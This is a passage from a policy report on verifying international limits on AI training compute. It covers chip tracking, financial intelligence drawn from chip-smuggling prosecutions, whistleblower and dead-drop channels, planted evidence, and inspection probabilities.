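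Some of the hardware needed to track chips already exists. Nvidia's H100 and its successors contain a key that lets them sign messages, which older chips such as the A100 cannot do. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was building software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software would be available first for Blackwell chips. Installing it would be optional, so it would help honest owners keep track of their chips, but someone evading the limits could leave it out.

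The original text of the Chip Security Act, a US bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location checks on controlled AI chips before export. Such a rule would not cover chips already abroad, chips that stay in the United States or chips that other countries design and make.

### Licences that expire

Offline licensing would make a missing chip stop working once its licence expired. The authority would renew the licence at intervals, but only if the owner could still account for the chip. The chip would not need a permanent internet connection, because the owner could deliver each new licence as a file.

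The length of the licence determines how much computing a diverted chip can do before it stops. With 90-day licences, 10,000 H100s running at full speed could perform almost 8 × 10^25 FLOP after the last renewal. With seven-day licences, they could perform about 6 × 10^24, but the authority would have to process renewals for millions of chips every week.

Koopmanschap and Barten list a version of licensing that uses firmware, the basic software built into a device, and say it would reduce the need for inspectors. Nvidia opposes any such control, and said in August 2025 that its chips contained no "kill switches". Rival states would have to agree on who issued the licences, because the issuer could shut down the other side's data centres.

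*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that evaders will be able to get around chips' security features until much more research is done, and warns that insecure chips may need replacing. Location checks and licences would therefore strengthen the registry for new chips long before they helped much with existing ones.

### Chinese production and chips outside the count

Chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers appear in neither TSMC's records nor customs data. According to Epoch AI, Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer it tracks, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024. At the speeds Rahman lists, 49 of these equal just under 16 H100s, so the year's output was worth about 65,000 H100s, nearly enough for Rahman's largest case.

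Domestic chips now seem to make up most of China's recorded stock. Epoch's median estimate is that China bought 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute through official channels. The other 700,000 or so of the 1.12 million come mostly from Huawei, with some from the American firm AMD. Epoch assigns all of Huawei's output to Chinese customers as a group, so the public figures don't link it to particular companies.

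The factories are large and well known, but how much they produce is uncertain. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could count chips there as they would at TSMC. If it stayed outside, other governments would have to estimate its output from intelligence and its purchases of equipment and materials, and the error could easily exceed the 75,000 chips in Rahman's case.

Other chips are outside the scope of Epoch's count. Epoch tracks five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which it says account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Its records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. Its ownership totals also exclude unsold stock, and Nvidia alone held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

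Consumer graphics cards are a larger omission, since the *Agora* run relied mostly on them. If the registry's threshold were set just above consumer cards, an evader could buy them in bulk. Including them would require tracking millions of cards through private owners and second-hand sales.

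## Following payments and purchases

Someone has to pay for a chip even if no registry lists it. Financial intelligence is the use of bank reports, company records and invoices to work out who is buying what. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to known chip makers, and compare both with customs data.

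### What the records show

Banks, suppliers and tax offices already keep most of the records that a verifier would want.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can reveal | What removes the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | Banks | Sums too large for the customer's business, or money from an unexpected country | Intermediaries that fit the cover story |
| Company ownership | Registries and banks | One owner behind several buyers | Stand-in owners |
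| Orders and invoices | Server makers and dealers | Type and number of chips, and the stated user | A false user |
| Insurance and loans | Insurers and lenders | Value and address of the equipment | Paying in full and going uninsured |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | Many chips hired for months | Accounts in several names |
| Hiring | Tax offices and recruiters | AI specialists at a firm with no visible product | Employment through unrelated firms |

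A bank knows who sent a payment, when, and how much it was. It usually sees an invoice only if it is lending money for the purchase or its staff ask for one. The server maker knows which chips it sold but often relies on the buyer to name the final user. A front company can satisfy each of them separately, so investigators gain most by comparing the bank's records with the server maker's.

Ownership records in the United States have a large gap because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their real owners to the government.

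In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for a tax office to follow. But a developer who relied on published training methods might need very few of them.

### From a bank to an investigator

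In the United States, a report of a suspicious payment takes the following route:

1. Software at the bank compares a customer's payments with what the bank expects from that kind of business, and raises an alert.
2. An employee checks the account and may ask the customer for invoices or contracts.
3. If payments of $5,000 or more still look suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. It normally has 30 days to do this, and it may not tell the customer.
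4. FinCEN adds the report to a database that investigators and prosecutors can search.
5. An investigator who finds the report uses a subpoena to get the underlying account records, which can serve as evidence in court.

Wasil and colleagues describe a bank report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme. The investigators made several arrests and seized more than $100 million. Because such reports are confidential, court papers rarely mention them, and outsiders usually can't tell whether one started a given case.

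American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, so investigators need a way to pick out the relevant ones. In November 2023, FinCEN and the Commerce Department asked banks to add a keyword to any report about suspected evasion of export controls. Enforcing a limit on training compute would need a similar keyword. It would also need a list of warning signs, because a bank employee has little reason to suspect a local company that buys servers.

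### What an evader has to buy besides chips

Chips make up about half the hardware cost. Rahman multiplies their price by 1.64 to get the price of complete servers, then by 1.23 to include the equipment that joins servers into a cluster. The 10^25 FLOP run over 34 small sites needs about $15 million of chips (544 of them) and roughly $15 million of other hardware. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $1.2 million over 740 days. The evader must also pay for cooling, power equipment, premises and staff.

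An evader could divide this spending among 34 companies, each buying about $900,000 of hardware, which a university department might also spend. But each company would need a registration, bank account, supplier, lease, electricity contract and internet connection. At six records per site, this run would leave about 200 records, and the 10^26 FLOP run, with 4,706 sites, would leave about 28,000.

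Rahman compares splitting up purchases to splitting up cash payments, which money-laundering investigators already know how to detect, and suggests auditing organisations suspected of secretly buying computing equipment. A buyer who uses more suppliers is also more likely to meet an undercover agent. Scher proposes sting operations aimed at chip owners willing to sell or rent to secret projects.

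Suppose each front company has a 1% chance that somebody reports it and an investigator follows up. With 34 companies, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^34 ≈ 29%.

With 4,706 companies, investigators would be practically certain to catch at least one. With two, enough for the 10^24 FLOP run, the chance is only 2%. Catching one company would expose the others only if they shared something investigators could trace, such as an owner, an accountant or a source of money.

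### What exposed the chip smugglers

The best evidence on how these methods work comes from cases against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five American cases with 14 defendants. Some have pleaded guilty, but many of the details remain allegations.

ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, had the clearest mismatch between where it shipped goods and who paid it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the stated recipients had paid ALX. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid it instead, including a $1 million payment in January 2024. Investigators compared export records with business records and company websites, then searched the office and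 found messages about sending chips through Malaysia.

Payments to another Californian dealer, Greg Lui's Earthmade Computer, matched the paperwork much better. Prosecutors accuse Lui of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). In 2024, Earthmade received over $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia, one of the countries where its customers supposedly were. A bank could still have asked why shipping companies were paying for servers.

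In one order, Earthmade bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million and sent them to Kuala Lumpur. The evidence that they went on to China is an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone there.

The best-documented case is that of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman. In October 2025, he and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The company was inactive from its founding in 2014 until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Over the next eight months, working from a vacant office, Hsu ordered $160.8 million of Nvidia chips and paid $53 million. More than $50 million in transfers originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

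The Wire China used court documents to reconstruct the scheme, which involved about 7,000 H100 and H200 chips. Hsu told the seller, Lenovo, that the chips in the first order, worth $10.8 million, would stay in the United States, but they went through Singapore to Hong Kong without trouble. In January 2025, a Hong Kong firm called Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 more chips. A dormant company that suddenly passes on foreign money within days of receiving it is a standard sign of a front.

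No public evidence shows that a bank's report stopped Hsu. Commerce Department agents detained part of the second order in Atlanta in February. The smugglers then used warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In May, agents seized chips from a New Jersey warehouse after a tip. The smugglers thought the chips had been stolen and paid an undercover agent $1 million to get them back.

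The records were more useful for working out who was behind the orders. On paper, Fortune Global belongs to a person named Wang Lei. But The Wire China found that Fortune Global's website had been set up with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. One of Fortune Global's suppliers had also called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings.

Even an obviously odd buyer can get some chips through. Janford Realtor, a Florida company, never took part in a property deal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that it was a front for exporting 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, in a scheme that received over $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing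 H100s. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Janford allegedly paid one chip supplier $2 million, an unusual expense for a real estate company.

### A $2.5 billion customer

The largest case involves a buyer with a plausible reason to want servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of the servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

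In August 2025, the manufacturer's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a surveillance camera filmed people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. One of them, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in autumn 2026. The manufacturer is very likely Super Micro, according to the Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors have not charged the company, and a co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

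Checking for other purchases might have exposed Company-1 sooner. Earthmade paid about $280,000 for a server with eight H100s, and at that price $2.5 billion buys roughly 8,900 servers. Running them would take about 85 megawatts, so a genuine operator would have leases, cooling equipment and electricity bills on that scale. Company-1 could plausibly have claimed for a few months, but not for two years, that the servers were waiting for a data centre to open.

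Those servers would contain about 71,000 H100s, nearly as many as the 75,000 in Rahman's 10^26 FLOP run. The true number is uncertain because some servers held newer, more expensive chips. Rahman calls purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars "easily detectable" when private companies make them in market economies. Company-1's orders suggest this is too optimistic if the buyer can pass for an ordinary data centre operator.

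In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Officials will therefore see orders like Company-1's before the servers leave. The rule would not have caught Hsu's first order, which Lenovo treated as a domestic sale.

### Who can escape

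Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators found. At Earthmade's price per chip, the cases above add up to about 30,000 chips, counting only the $510 million from Company-1 that prosecutors have traced to a particular few weeks. If all of Company-1's servers went to China, the total would be about 87,000. Both figures are far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most smuggling has never reached an American court.

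The smugglers also had to lie about where the chips were going, and their money came from abroad. Someone secretly breaking a compute limit might avoid both problems. A company that bought chips at home for a forbidden training run would need to lie only about their use. Its payments would look normal unless investigators could compare them with a chip registry and find, for example, an invoice for chips that no declared site had received.

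Small purchases are hard to notice. Lenovo's division for servers and data centre equipment had sales of $17.7 billion in 2025, according to The Wire China. The hardware for the 10^24 FLOP run costs about 1/11,000 of that, and the hardware for 10^25 FLOP about 1/580. Financial records of purchases this small can help confirm a suspicion from another source, but are unlikely to raise one.

A state can avoid most of these checks at home. It can pay from its own budget, order its banks to report nothing and buy chips from its own factories. But when it imports chips, the seller and often a foreign bank hold records the state doesn't control. Even if Chinese banks had reported nothing about the transfers to Hao Global, American investigators could still have traced the money that arrived in Texas.

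Financial intelligence is most useful against companies and criminal groups that spend at least tens of millions of dollars in countries whose governments want to catch them. It could also help trace chips bought before a registry existed, including the roughly one million with no known owner. But US law generally requires banks to keep payment records for only five years. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, so banks may begin discarding records of the earliest purchases in 2027.

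## Insider reports, dead drops and planted evidence

An engineer who helped train a forbidden model will still remember it after the bank has deleted the payment records. Insiders also know things that no instrument can measure. A meter can show that a building uses a lot of electricity, but only someone involved can tell an inspector that it is one of thirty sites training the same model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to get this knowledge. Whistleblower programmes invite people to report violations. In interviews, people may reveal a violation by accident, for instance when two colleagues contradict each other. Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders without permission. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start at short notice because they need no new equipment.

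### Who knows what

Many kinds of people would know something about a hidden site, but most would see only part of the operation.

| Who | What they could report | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | That the run exists, and its size | Where the chips are |
| Managers and officials who ordered it | The whole plan | Very little, but they have the most to lose |
| Builders, maintenance and security staff | An address and the equipment there | What the chips are computing |
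| Suppliers of chips, power and equipment | Deliveries and customers | Whether the stated use is true |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Which companies belong together | The technical purpose |
| People who divert chips or defeat monitoring | Which records are false | The rest of the project |

OpenAI credited 287 of its own people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres. A hidden project could need fewer researchers, because AI systems are taking over more of the engineering, but people would still have to install the chips and replace broken parts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests training such systems to report violations, but admits that a violator could remove this behaviour.

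### How a report reaches the verifier

A government that controls the phone network and the office cameras can stop a message or identify its sender. Ordinary encryption protects a message in transit, but not if the sender's computer is compromised or their screen is on camera. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes regular visits to a building near the employer's offices that the verifier has secured. All the relevant staff would go and stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not draw suspicion to anyone.

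During the visit, employees could check what their employer has declared. The employer would load its declarations onto a computer, and an employee would read the parts that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room, but neither could see the screen. The employee could then tell the verifier, in private, whether those parts are true. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance what the verifier may ask, and nobody could hand over models, data or code.

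The employer could send the wrong people, but the verifier can check visitors against published papers and social media and test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require. Each stand-in is also another person who could expose the deception. Cost also limits attendance, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees and only a small share could attend.

Scher adds a cheaper measure, in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is going on. It would do little against a competent adversary. Scher also considers lie detectors, which the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) use on all their staff. Scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening, so a suspicious result could justify further questions but not prove anything.

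A larger gap is that the visits and statements cover only organisations that have declared themselves, so nobody from a secret project would come to the verifier's building. Interviewers could still ask staff at declared companies about former colleagues who left for jobs that nobody can describe.

### Rewards and protection

The usual model for paying informants is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. It gives people between 10% and 30% of the penalties collected because of their information, protects them against retaliation and lets them report anonymously through a lawyer. Scher reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three insiders revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The bank settled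 for $415 million, and the three received $83 million, 20% of the settlement.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would copy this model for American export controls. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* sets out the terms:

- The Commerce Department's export control office must open a secure reporting site within 120 days of the bill becoming law.
- It must investigate credible reports within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days.
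- Informants receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected.
- Employers may not dismiss or harass them.

Foreign citizens could also claim rewards under the House version, according to Rep. Kean's office. This matters because much of the smuggling runs through other countries.

The bill is not yet law. A House committee approved the House version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its own version on 20 May without opposition. The latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is "held at the desk", meaning the House has received the Senate's bill but not acted on it. In November, lawmakers were pressing to attach chip bills to the annual defence bill, but this one is not among the three named in The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Bills lapse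 if they have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January.

Even if the Act passes, it will cover illegal exports but not illegal training. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs, but a share of the fines might be a poor reward for informants. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, so an informant would get at most $300,000, less than many engineers at leading AI companies earn in a year. A front company with no assets might pay no fine. Governments could avoid these problems by paying a fixed sum or a share of the value of the chips they seize.

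Rewards also give people a reason to invent accusations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends paying only for claims that someone else can confirm. Safety may matter more than money to insiders in a hostile state, and Scher suggests offering asylum to their families as well.

### Why spreading a run helps the verifier

A cluster in one building needs one set of builders, guards and technicians. If an evader spreads the run over many sites, people must equip and maintain each one, and Rahman argues that the exposure grows in proportion to the number of sites. The calculation is the same as for front companies, except that p is now the chance that each person reports in a given year, independently of the others. If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one report in a year is about 5% for a group of 50 and about 86% for 2,000.

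It's less clear that a spread-out run would involve 2,000 people who know enough to report it. If two technicians need two days to set up each of the 4,706 sites in Rahman's largest case, about 75 technicians could install everything in a year. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the 75,000 chips would break down about 36 times a day, which 18 technicians on duty could handle with two visits each. With engineers and managers, the total might be 200 people, and the chance of a report would be 18% a year.

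Thousands of landlords, electricians and delivery drivers would also see the sites, but each would probably see only one, and a site below the registration limit looks legal. The useful witnesses are the people who know that several sites belong together.

### Testing the assumptions

People in the same project don't decide independently whether to report. The evader picks them for loyalty, pays them from the same budget and threatens them with the same punishment. Suppose the evader is equally likely to have vetted everybody well or badly. Each person's chance of reporting, p, is 0.01% with good vetting and 0.19% with bad vetting, so the average is still 0.1%. For 2,000 people, the chance of at least one report is 18% in the first case and 98% in the second, or 58% overall, compared with 86% if everybody decided independently.

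Influence between colleagues can also help the verifier. Two engineers who discover they share doubts may report together when neither would have reported alone. Once somebody has reported, others may follow to protect themselves, which makes the evidence stronger.

The figure of 0.1% is only an illustration. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to estimate the real rate in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He used three secrets that had come out: the NSA's internet surveillance, the FBI's unreliable hair analysis, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. From the number of people involved in each and the years before exposure, he calculated the yearly chance that any one person would give the secret away. It ranged from about 4 in a million in the NSA case to about 245 in a million in the FBI case.

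| People who know | p = 0.1% (illustration) | Grimes's highest rate | Grimes's lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 18% | 5% | 0.08% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 39% | 0.8% |

Using the lowest rate, Grimes concluded that a plot meant to last five years should involve no more than about 2,500 people. He wanted to show that plots on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon fail. A hidden training run is much smaller, and on his figures it could easily stay secret for years.

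Critics have attacked both the sample and the headcounts. The sample has only three cases, all of them exposed, so it leaves out every plot that stayed secret and makes the estimated rates too high. The headcounts make the rates too low. For the surveillance case, Grimes counted about 30,000 people, roughly the whole staff of the NSA, although most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 had known, the rate would have been a hundred times higher.

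Rewards and a safe channel might raise the rate, since nobody offered them in these three cases. But a report only helps if it reaches the verifier and somebody acts on it. If p is 0.1% and investigators follow up one report in four, the chance of at least one useful report from 2,000 people falls from 86% to 39%.

### Strong against companies, weak against states

In its blog post on distributed training, MIRI expects a secret network to need "tens of thousands of nodes" with technicians visiting each one, and says nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. It concludes that whistleblowers, chip tracking and inspections together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could hide such a network.

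Rahman's own paper is more cautious, rating whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other non-state groups but giving them a low rating against states. The blog post's node count is also several times higher than in Rahman's largest case. The run that breaks MIRI's ban needs two sites and perhaps five people. Even at the generous rate, the chance that any of them would report it is 0.5% a year.

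An evader who cannot guarantee that everyone will keep quiet may still be unlikely to be reported. At Grimes's highest rate, a group of 200 people would produce no report in a given year 95% of the time.

Insiders in a state's project live under the government they would be reporting, so a reporting programme run by another country can't easily reach or protect them. The state can also divide the work so that few people understand it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. The project stayed out of the newspapers, but scientists such as Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to Moscow. Intelligence agencies that recruit a few well-placed insiders may therefore learn more about state projects than a reporting website would.

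A government that wants to comply can make reporting easier. Scher points to a 1973 order by the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, that all employees report activities outside the agency's legal powers. Scher suggests that leaders who sign an AI agreement give a similar instruction in public.

### Two uses of dead drops

A dead drop is a hidden place, physical or digital, where one person leaves material for another without meeting them. The term seems to be missing from the literature on compute governance, although several authors propose anonymous reporting channels that serve the same purpose. Dead drops matter to verification because both evaders and informants can use them.

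Operators who pass data or orders by hand leave no record with an internet provider, so a verifier can't learn about the exchange by monitoring traffic. But a courier has to travel to the handover site, and investigators can follow them. Each courier is also another insider who could report the operation. A training run spread over many sites would still need the network, because its nodes exchange updates far too often for couriers to carry them.

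The FBI agent Robert Hanssen used dead drops to pass secrets to Moscow on and off for two decades. The FBI identified him from a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer, which included a recording of his voice and a bag with his fingerprints. Agents then watched him and arrested him in February 2001, after he left a package under a footbridge in a Virginia park. The FBI caught him through an insider and physical surveillance, and traffic monitoring would have missed the package.

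Informants can use the same method to leave evidence for a verifier without meeting anyone. News organisations already run digital versions, the best known of which, SecureDrop, was originally called DeadDrop. Sources upload files through Tor, a network that hides where they are connecting from, and receive a code name that lets them return to read journalists' questions. The scheduled visits to the verifier's building would be safer for someone whose computer is under surveillance.

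### What makes anonymous evidence usable

The verifier may not be able to question an anonymous informant or judge their motives, so the evidence needs details that someone else can confirm.

Mordechai Vanunu's evidence met this test. Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, secretly took about 60 photographs inside it and gave them to the Sunday Times in 1986. The paper had been fooled by forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, so it asked nuclear experts to study the pictures, and the physicist Frank Barnaby questioned Vanunu at length about the equipment and processes. They concluded that Israel could have made 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. American teams had visited Dimona in the 1960s without finding any evidence of weapons work.

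Vanunu's photographs were convincing because they matched a real technical process that he could explain. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

In a compute case, an informant could send the serial numbers of chips, which the verifier could look up in a chip registry. Numbers that belong to chips missing from a declared site would be a strong lead but not proof, since smugglers have copied serial numbers. An informant could in principle also get a newer Nvidia chip to sign a random number that the verifier had published. This would show that the informant had access to that chip, though not where it was.

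Screenshots and training logs are easy to fake. A trained model is much harder to fake, because someone must have trained any model that outperforms every known one, though testers would have to rule out a modified copy of a published model. But asking informants to copy models would spread the technology that the agreement restricts, which is one reason to keep models out of any reporting scheme.

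The verifier also needs to know who has handled the evidence. When a file arrives, the verifier can record its hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The hash can't show what happened to the file before then, which was the problem with the documents on Iran's nuclear work. The United States obtained them in 2004, reportedly from a laptop that a source had smuggled out of Iran, and shared them with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2005. They described explosives tests and work on fitting a new payload into the nose of a missile.

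Iran called the documents forgeries but accepted that some of the facts in them were correct. The IAEA could not show Iran many of the originals, because the countries that had supplied them refused permission. The journalist Gareth Porter argued that the missile drawings showed a nose cone that Iran had already replaced. Because the agency could not publicly establish where the documents had come from, it relied on independent confirmation. In 2011, it judged the information credible overall, because it matched material from more than ten countries and the agency's own inquiries. It concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, which Iran still denies.

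Finally, the evidence has to point to something inspectors can visit, and they have to visit before anybody acts on the evidence. The case of Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories is a warning. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany, claimed to have worked on lorries fitted out to make biological weapons. German intelligence passed on reports of his interviews but did not let American analysts question him. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003.

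Janabi had described lorries driving through a building near Baghdad. Satellite images showed a wall across their route, which American analysts explained away as temporary or as a deception. A second informant appeared to support the story, although American military intelligence had already labelled him a fabricator. UN inspectors visited days after Powell's speech and found the wall but no laboratory. The inspection had worked, but the United States had committed itself to the claim and invaded the following month. Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

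### Planted evidence

Janabi wanted asylum, but a state might plant false evidence to frame a rival, use up the verifier's inspections or make genuine informants look unreliable. In 2003, the IAEA received documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its staff quickly identified them as forgeries, partly because one letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years earlier.

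False tips can far outnumber true ones even if nobody plants them. Suppose 1 tip in 100 is true, and a check of the registry supports 90% of true tips and 5% of false ones. Of 10,000 tips, the check would support 90 true ones and 495 false ones, so a supported tip would have only a 15% chance of being true. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would raise that chance to about 77%. A second check that relied on the same source as the first would add almost nothing. This was part of the problem with the intelligence on Iraq, where analysts counted unreliable reports as confirmation of one another.

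Forgers can prepare documents for the checks they expect, so the most useful records are those that other people made before the accusation. If somebody put real chips in a rival's warehouse and then reported them, the registry would show who last held the chips, and past electricity bills would show whether anyone had been running them. If the accused state controls the electricity company, though, the bills can't clear it.

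## Inspections and monitoring on site

Tips and registry entries can point to a building, but inspectors eventually have to visit it. At a suspected site, they need to find out whether there are any AI chips. At a declared site, where the chips are already known, they need to find out what the chips are computing, because an evader can pass off forbidden training as permitted work.

### The right to visit a suspected site

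The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for challenge inspections. Any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The suspected state has no right to refuse, but it is allowed to cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

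No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even of Syria, whose declaration the convention's inspectors repeatedly called incomplete. A request amounts to a public accusation, often based on intelligence the accuser would rather keep secret, and the accuser would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has a better record, but it allowed inspections only at sites that the inspected country had declared. Each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year. Both governments paused the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired almost six years after the last visit.

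The IAEA came closer to a real challenge in North Korea. Its samples did not match North Korea's declared plutonium, and American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste stores. In February 1993, the agency asked to see them. North Korea refused, and a month later announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal strengthened suspicion, but inspectors never got into the stores.

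An AI agreement could give each side a fixed number of inspections a year, as New START did, and let them use these at undeclared sites too. An inspection would then be routine and seem less like an accusation.

### What 18 visits a year could find

Disagreement over the number of on-site inspections helped to sink a complete ban on nuclear tests. That number was what separated the two sides in early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union offered three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

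Inspections mattered because the seismometers of the time could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and one of them was a test. Seven visits would have had a 14% chance of reaching the right place, and three visits 6%. If better instruments had cut the unexplained tremors to ten, three visits would have had a 30% chance, a larger gain than the four disputed visits would have brought.

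The United States and the Soviet Union had not settled their dispute over on-site inspections when they signed a test ban treaty in August 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory, but it did not ban underground tests.

The same reasoning applies to hidden chips. If p is the share of candidate addresses that hold a hidden site and n is the number of random visits, then

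chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 100 of 10,000 candidate sites are secret training sites, 18 random visits have about a 16.5% chance of finding at least one. If utility records, payments or tips narrow the candidates to 500 without excluding any of the secret sites, the chance rises to about 98%. Rahman's smaller distributed runs would be much harder to find.

| Hidden sites | 18 visits among 10,000 candidates | 18 visits among 500 candidates |
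|---|---|---|
| 2 (10^24 FLOP) | 0.4% | 7% |
| 34 (10^25 FLOP) | 6% | 72% |
| 100 | 16.5% | 98% |

The result depends heavily on how many of the real sites are on the shorter list. If the list contained only 50 of the 100, the chance of finding at least one would drop from 98% to about 85%. Even if the list contained all 100, 18 visits would find only three or four of them on average.

### When sites move between visits

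Moving chips between addresses doesn't change the odds that a purely random visit will find some, because those odds depend only on how many addresses hold chips that day. It does stop inspectors from ruling out addresses they have already visited, since chips may arrive at a yard a week after inspectors have cleared it. This matters little at 18 visits a year, because clearing even 500 addresses would take 28 years even if no chips moved.

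The greater harm is that the shortlist goes out of date. Suppose each hidden site moves once a month to an address that isn't on the list, and investigators need 15 days to turn a lead into a visit. By then half the sites have moved, p falls from 20% to 10%, and the chance of finding at least one falls from 98% to 85%. If investigators need 27 days, nine in ten sites have moved and the chance falls to about 30%.

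Advance notice gives an evader the same opportunity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the suspected state can have as little as 12 hours' warning before inspectors land, but it may then take up to 108 hours to let them in. Those five days may be enough to empty a small site. The convention therefore requires the state to log every vehicle that leaves in the meantime, and inspectors may check vehicles at the exits once they reach the perimeter. They may not search private cars. Negotiators would have to drop that exemption for AI chips, which are small enough to carry out in a car.

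Inspectors can still find evidence at a site after it has been emptied. In September 2018, Israel's prime minister named a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret store of nuclear material. The shipping containers had gone by the time IAEA inspectors took samples in early 2019, but the samples contained particles of processed uranium. Servers leave no comparable residue, so inspectors would have to rely on a power connection too large for an empty yard, a fibre line, and any records from the electricity meter and the haulage company.

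### What one node can reveal

Finding one node of a distributed training run can reveal far more of the run than the chips at that site, because each node needs information about the others to work with them.

| What inspectors find | What they could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | How large the model is and, after testing, how far training has got |
| The training program and its settings | Whether the node works alone, and which network addresses it contacts |
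| Records of updates received | Roughly how many other nodes take part |
| Serial numbers of the chips | The last recorded buyer, and what else that buyer bought |
| Lease, electricity and internet accounts | Names and payments that other sites share |

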